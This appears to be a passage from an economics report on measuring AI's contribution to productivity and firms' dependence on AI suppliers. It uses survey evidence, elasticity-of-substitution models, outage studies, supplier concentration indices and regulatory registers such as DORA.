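In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Christos Makridis, Highfill and Samuels compared smaller units by combining Gallup's survey of workers with data on output and employment for each industry in each state. Where workers reported frequent AI use in 2025–2026, real output had grown faster since 2020. They did not find the same pattern in the Census survey of firms, which they could use only by industry.

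The contrast is a good reason to collect more detailed data, but it is weak evidence of an effect of AI use. The output figures end in 2024, before the period covered by Gallup's data on AI use. Fast-growing places may have had more money to spend on AI, or more of the kind of work people use it for.

Managers report small effects from AI so far. Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% on average, and to lower employment by 0.7%. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that American executives were more optimistic and that AI had already raised productivity, though the measured gains were smaller than the perceived ones. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand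 rather than cost cutting. This fits poorly with the BEA result that AI-intensive industries saved on inputs but did not grow significantly faster.

In a Federal Reserve staff assessment, Carollo and colleagues judge AI's effect on productivity to be small so far, partly because most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In July, another Federal Reserve note found limited signs of broad change in output and employment, although financial markets had reacted strongly to news about AI. The economist Alex Imas wrote *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the aggregate figures, and he thinks the revised data show signs of gains from AI. His assessment and the one by Carollo and colleagues differ mainly on what caused the recent improvement in productivity, which the latter attributes to factors that predate generative AI.

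### Counting the hours saved

Workers can also report how much time AI saves them. Bick, Blandin and Deming put the saving at 1.4% of all work hours in late 2024. If workers use all that time to produce more at their usual rate, output per hour rises by about 1.4%. Labour is only part of the cost of production. With the labour share of 57% that Acemoglu uses, total factor productivity rises by about 0.8%, before subtracting what firms pay for the AI.

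The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* objects to estimates that assume people put all the time they save to productive use. If workers spend half of the saved time on longer breaks or extra meetings, the gains in output and output per hour both halve. But if employees go home early and their employer records the shorter day, output per hour rises even though output does not.

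The Census release from August 2026 shows how much such estimates depend on what a survey asks. It reports that 55% of workers use AI and that a third save one to two hours per task, but the total time saved also depends on how often they do such tasks. If the third refers to AI users, about 18% of all workers save time this way. Assuming they save 1.5 hours per task, the total is less than 0.2% of all work hours if each does one such task a month, and about 3.4% if each does one every working day.

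Estimates based on hours saved are compatible with the Federal Reserve's view. If the time saved grew from zero to 1.4% of hours worked over two years, and workers used half of that time productively, output per hour would have grown by an extra 0.35 percentage points a year. Ordinary variation in productivity growth could hide an increase that small.

### Better questions and linked records

The simplest reform is to keep survey questions consistent over time. Highfill and Samuels want the Census Bureau to keep its definition of AI and its answer options the same, and to publish more industry detail. They could not use answers from earlier surveys about whether firms used AI a little or a lot, because other years had no comparable data. Goldschlag recommends that the Annual Business Survey cover AI every year, with a fixed core of questions and a changing supplement.

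Highfill and Samuels also call for data on each industry's AI spending and for matching price indexes. These data would begin to fill the missing AI row in the input–output tables. The Census Bureau planned to ask about AI expenses in its 2025 Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which replaced seven older surveys. The results for 2024 came out only in November 2026, according to Newsroom America, so the first spending figures may not arrive until late 2027.

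A spending question takes firms more effort to answer than a yes-or-no question. If the yes-or-no question, asked every two weeks, takes half a minute and 25,000 firms answer each round, answering takes about 5,400 hours a year in total. If each of the roughly 350,000 companies in the annual survey needed an hour to find its AI invoices, the total would be 350,000 hours. Many would find no separate charge because the AI is part of an office package or an insurance system, so spending data would cover direct purchases well but miss much of the embedded AI.

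Coyle and Poquiz favour measuring tasks and time use. A claims handler might record that assessing photographs of damaged cars took 12 hours a week before AI and 7 afterwards, and what she did with the other 5. These records would replace the assumption about saved time with an observation. The method would also capture unpaid work, such as a household doing its own tax return with a chatbot. However, keeping a diary burdens participants, and agencies could afford only small samples and occasional rounds. The task categories would also need frequent revision as AI took over more of the work.

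Goldschlag's proposals rely more on records that governments already hold. The Census Bureau could match firms' answers about AI to the unemployment insurance records that employers file for each worker, then compare hiring and departures at firms that do and do not use AI. AI companies could share lists of their business customers for matching under the same confidentiality rules. Firms would have no extra forms, but the Census Bureau would need agreements with individual states, legal approval and staff to check the matches. Adding workers' occupations would be harder still because most states do not collect them, though Washington state has begun to require employers to report them.

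Linked records would address the main weakness of the BEA regressions. Economists could compare restaurants that use AI with those that do not, since the industry's recovery from the pandemic would affect both groups. The unemployment insurance records contain jobs and earnings but no output, so a productivity study would also need each firm's revenue and purchases from the annual surveys. Better-run firms may also adopt AI sooner, so economists would have to follow the same firms from before they adopted it.

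## Measuring dependence on AI

Dependence on AI is the output that would be lost if AI, or one supplier of it, became scarce. Spending shares and adoption rates can't measure it. Suppose two insurers spend the same share of their budgets on AI, and both report in a survey that they use it. One uses it to draft letters that its clerks could write themselves. The other has laid off its claims handlers and settles claims with AI. If the AI stops working, the first insurer's work slows for a few hours, while the second stops paying claims. The insurers differ in how easily they could replace AI and how long that would take.

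Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily firms can replace one input with another. If the price of AI rises by 1% relative to wages and firms respond by using 2% less AI relative to labour, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 0.2% less, it is 0.2. At an elasticity of zero, firms need AI and labour in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels.

### What a 2% input can cost

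Suppose an economy makes its output, Y, from AI, A, and everything else, L. A standard way to model this is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

Y = [s × A^ρ + (1 − s) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here s is AI's share of costs, 2%. A, L and Y are measured relative to their normal levels, so each starts at 1. When σ is 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes Y = A^s × L^(1−s), the Cobb–Douglas case in which AI's share of spending never changes.

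If the supply of AI halves and σ is 0.2, output falls by 6.3%. In this case ρ is −4 and 0.5^−4 is 16, so the term in brackets is 0.02 × 16 + 0.98 = 1.30, and output falls to 1.30^(−1/4) = 0.937 of its original level. The table gives output losses for other cases. Its second column uses the first-order rule from Hulten's theorem, which multiplies the fall in supply by AI's 2% share.

| Fall in AI supply | First-order rule | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.2 |
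|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 73% |

The elasticity of substitution has almost no effect on the damage from a 1% shortage, but it determines whether a 90% shortage causes a mild recession or a collapse. Baqaee and Farhi extended Hulten's theorem to account for it. In their model of American industries, a large setback in oil and gas does more damage than one in retail trade, although retail is the bigger industry.

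The spending share reflects dependence only after a shortage has happened. If AI supply halves and the elasticity is 0.2, AI's price rises about 23-fold and its share of spending rises from 2% to 25%. If the elasticity is 2, the share falls to 1.4%. Baqaee and Farhi use the change in share to improve the first-order rule, in effect replacing the share before the shock with the average of the shares before and after. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, their correction raises the estimated loss from 0.23% of world output to 0.61%. Making the same correction for AI before a shortage requires assuming an elasticity.

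A low elasticity also limits the gains from AI. In the example with σ at 0.2, an unlimited supply of AI would raise output by only 0.5%. The small productivity effects that Federal Reserve economists have found so far are therefore not evidence that losing AI would do little harm.

### What is known about the elasticity

Baqaee and Farhi cite several studies that find industries can barely substitute one input for another over a year or two, with elasticities well below 1 and sometimes close to zero. They find that substitution among firms in the same industry is easy, because a customer who loses one supplier can usually go to a competitor. If AI follows this pattern, the failure of one AI company would do limited damage, while a shortage of AI chips could do severe damage.

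Nobody has a reliable estimate of the whole economy's dependence on AI. The closest estimate is for software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted AI tools. The most advanced tools together raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. The economists attribute the gap to the human work, such as reviewing code, between writing a program and releasing it. Their results imply an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort needed at the next stage.

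With σ at 0.25, halving a 2% input lowers output by 4.3%. But this estimate of σ shouldn't go straight into the formula, because it measures how poorly extra code makes up for a shortage of reviewers. If AI is lost, the question is whether people can write the code that AI used to write. In the same model they can, because a developer's own code is a perfect substitute for reviewed AI code, although it takes her longer to produce. The economists also warn that software may not be a good guide to other industries.

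The constant-elasticity formula also omits a limit on the loss. A firm that can return to its old methods loses no more than it gained by adopting AI. In 2022, before ChatGPT, the United States already produced most of what it produces now, so a 73% loss is not credible today if firms have time to go back. The limit holds only while the old methods still exist.

The design firm with the $25 code generator shows how the limit can disappear. The tool cut the amount the firm pays programmers for each program from $85 to $55. If the firm loses the tool but can quickly hire more programmers, each program costs $5 more than before. If it can't, its remaining staff have 55 hours for every 85 they need, and the firm makes 35% fewer programs. The AI bill and the adoption rate are the same in both cases.

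Hiring would be harder if every design firm lost its tools at once, because they would all want the same programmers. It could also get harder over time. The payroll study found falling employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI, which suggests that fewer people may be learning some kinds of work on the job. Companies also stop updating manuals and software that nobody uses. The elasticity could therefore fall for years while spending on AI hardly changes.

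### Removing AI from an input–output table

Input–output economists use hypothetical extraction to estimate how much output an economy would lose without one of its industries. They delete the industry's row and column from the table, recalculate the other industries' output with the Leontief inverse, and compare total output before and after.

In the invented economy with a GDP of 1,000 and AI sales of 20, deleting AI lowers software output from 100 to 99.8 and the output of the rest of the economy from 979 to 975. GDP falls by about 20, or 2%, which is almost exactly AI's sales as a share of GDP. This is because the method assumes that AI's customers carry on as before and buy the missing input abroad, so the only domestic losses are AI's own value added and its purchases from other industries.

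If an economist instead assumes that customers cannot replace AI at all, all production stops, because every industry in that economy uses AI directly or through its suppliers. The estimate is therefore 2% or 100%, depending on an assumption about substitution that the table does not provide. Hypothetical extraction is more useful for tracing where AI is used, provided a statistical agency has built the missing AI row.

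### Outages as experiments

An outage takes AI away from its users without warning, which makes it the closest thing to an experiment. To use one, researchers need output recorded minute by minute, and stock exchanges are among the few places that record it. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading volume in American shares fell significantly while ChatGPT was down, especially for companies that had just released news. They used eight outages between February and August 2023, which lasted from 18 minutes to four hours, according to SMU, Cheng's university in Singapore. Xiaoxue He, in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, estimates that trading by private investors fell by 5.6% during ChatGPT outages.

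These studies show that some investors were relying on ChatGPT while they traded, but they don't show how much output was lost. Suppose a call centre normally answers 1,000 questions an hour but manages only 700 an hour during a two-hour outage, leaving 600 unanswered. If the staff answer 500 of those that evening, the loss is 100, and a researcher who looked only at the two hours would overstate it sixfold. But the loss from a two-hour outage is a poor guide to the loss from a two-month one, in which the call centre could neither postpone its work nor keep staff on overtime.

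Italy provided a longer test when its data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023) that the shares of Italian firms more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than those of less exposed firms. This measures investors' fears, which may have included further regulation. Evidence on actual work is weaker. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites research on a ChatGPT ban which found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of developers' output, though they closed fewer reported problems. A ban now could have much larger effects than Italy's, because ChatGPT was only four months old then and firms had hardly begun to reorganise around it.

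Most AI outages affect one provider, so they test how easily users can switch to another. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, and Gemini users also reported problems. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, points out that businesses had been using several providers as insurance against this kind of failure. There is no public evidence of a common cause. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* suggests that users and automated systems may have moved from one service to the next and overloaded it. If so, a provider is easy to replace only while its competitors have spare capacity, and studies of single outages will overstate how replaceable AI is.

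Researchers have many outages to study. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Anthropic's service for business software was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April, so it was down for roughly 20 hours. Zahn (2026), in *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, counted 8 hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude in the 90 days to early September. Such totals can miss partial failures. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, which describes a surge in outages, notes that a service may stay online while key functions such as log-in fail.

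Records of outages are also improving. Chu, Talluri and colleagues, in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, compiled failure and recovery data for eight services from three providers and studied which ones failed together. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) is an entry in a public log of AI incidents. But matching data on the output of the firms that lost access are missing. After each large outage, the Census Bureau could use its two-weekly survey to ask firms whether they postponed work, switched provider or lost sales.

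Firms could also arrange their own outages. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable! (2026)* is a diary study of knowledge workers who had to do without language models. In a larger version, a firm could withdraw AI from randomly chosen offices for a week and compare their output with that of the others. Few firms would volunteer the offices that depend on AI most, so even this experiment would probably understate the loss.

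### Suppliers at three levels

Dependence on a single supplier is easier to measure, because market shares are available for parts of the industry. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main hardware businesses as oligopolies protected by high barriers to entry. Nvidia leads in chip design, and a factory that can make the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 65% of the world cloud computing market. The market for AI models has more competitors, including several Chinese companies that publish their models for anyone to download.

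The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared market shares. Four model providers with 25% each give an index of 2,500. If three of them run on the same cloud and the fourth on another, the index for their clouds is 75² + 25², or 6,250. A bank that buys from two of the first three providers appears to have a backup, but one failure at the cloud company could disable both.

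Ownership also links the levels. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. An index that treats these companies as independent will understate the risk that they fail or change their terms together.

Concentration measures only part of dependence, because a single company could control a product that its customers would hardly miss. The index therefore has to be combined with evidence on how long customers take to switch. Applications on OpenRouter take about a week to adopt a new frontier model, which is probably close to the minimum switching time.

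Open-weight models offer some protection against losing a supplier, because a company that keeps a copy can go on using it even if the developer closes. The company still needs chips and electricity, so a copy doesn't protect it from a shortage of computing power. The open model may also perform worse than the one it replaces. Suppose an insurer's AI settles 90 of every 100 claims and staff handle the other 10. If the fallback model settles only 81, a tenth fewer, staff have to handle 19, nearly twice as many as before. If the insurer has no spare staff, customers will wait.

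### Registers of suppliers

European financial supervisors already collect some of the data needed to measure dependence. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial firms in the European Union keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how the three EU supervisors for banking, insurance and securities markets used these registers to choose which suppliers to oversee directly. The supervisors assessed each supplier's importance to the financial system, whether it supported firms' critical functions, and how easily firms could replace it.

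The supervisors designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that the supervisors' control over American cloud providers could be limited, even though the list includes some of those providers' European subsidiaries.

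A register of contracts can also miss AI that a bank buys indirectly. If the bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, or through a fraud-detection program, its contract is with Amazon or the program's publisher. Supervisors would need firms to list the models behind each service, the share of work that passes through them, and the time needed to replace them. With those entries, they could make a rough estimate of the damage from a failure:

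loss = daily value of the work × share that depends on the supplier × share the fallback cannot handle × days to replace

Suppose a bank's loan department does work worth $2 million a day, and 60% of it depends on one AI provider. If the provider fails, staff and older software can handle half of the dependent work, and replacing the provider takes five days. The bank would lose $3 million of work. It might pay the provider only $10,000 a day, so the five days of missed service would be worth $50,000 at the provider's prices. The most uncertain figures are the share of work the fallbacks can handle and the time needed to replace the provider, and firms would have to test their fallbacks to estimate them reliably.

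The registers cover only finance, which is a sensible place to start. Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, reports that outside suppliers caused a third of technology failures, according to the first annual figures under the act. In November 2026 a European Central Bank paper warned that financial institutions rely on a concentrated group of AI model and cloud providers, and could share risks even when they use AI for different tasks. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) adds that the paper called for better data on AI use.

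### Three companies and a warning

American legislators have had to judge dependence with much less data. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen compared these models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove, and warned that American firms were again building on technology that would be costly to replace.

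The committees spent seven months gathering documents, classified briefings and the views of industry and researchers, but their detailed evidence on the use of Chinese AI comes from three companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the report calls these cases illustrative. They show that heavy use is possible, but not how common it is. The committees acknowledge that much of the use is hard to track because a company can download a model once, modify it, rename it and build it into other products.

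Spending would have been a poor measure of dependence. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for a customer assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, but neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, so the total could be as low as $125,000, a small sum for a company of its size.

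The most useful figure in the investigation is DoorDash's estimate that replacing one model, which is part of a larger system, could take six months. This directly measures how fast a firm could substitute, though only for one model at one company. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports a much longer estimate from the committees, which expect removal to take several years if the models become established. Both could be right, since a company that knows which model it runs can plan a replacement, while a government would first have to find every copy. But the committees base their estimate on the comparison with Huawei, and software differs from radio equipment on thousands of towers.

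The effect of a Chinese supply cutoff is also uncertain. Companies could keep running the copies they have but might not get newer versions. The committees report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If models keep improving at their recent pace, existing copies would fall behind within months. The loss would then depend on the price and quality of American alternatives, which the committees say do not yet match the combination that Chinese models offer.

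The committees group some of their recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". An inventory of models would show how many companies use them and for what. To measure dependence, it would also have to record how long each company needs to switch and how much work it could do in the meantime.
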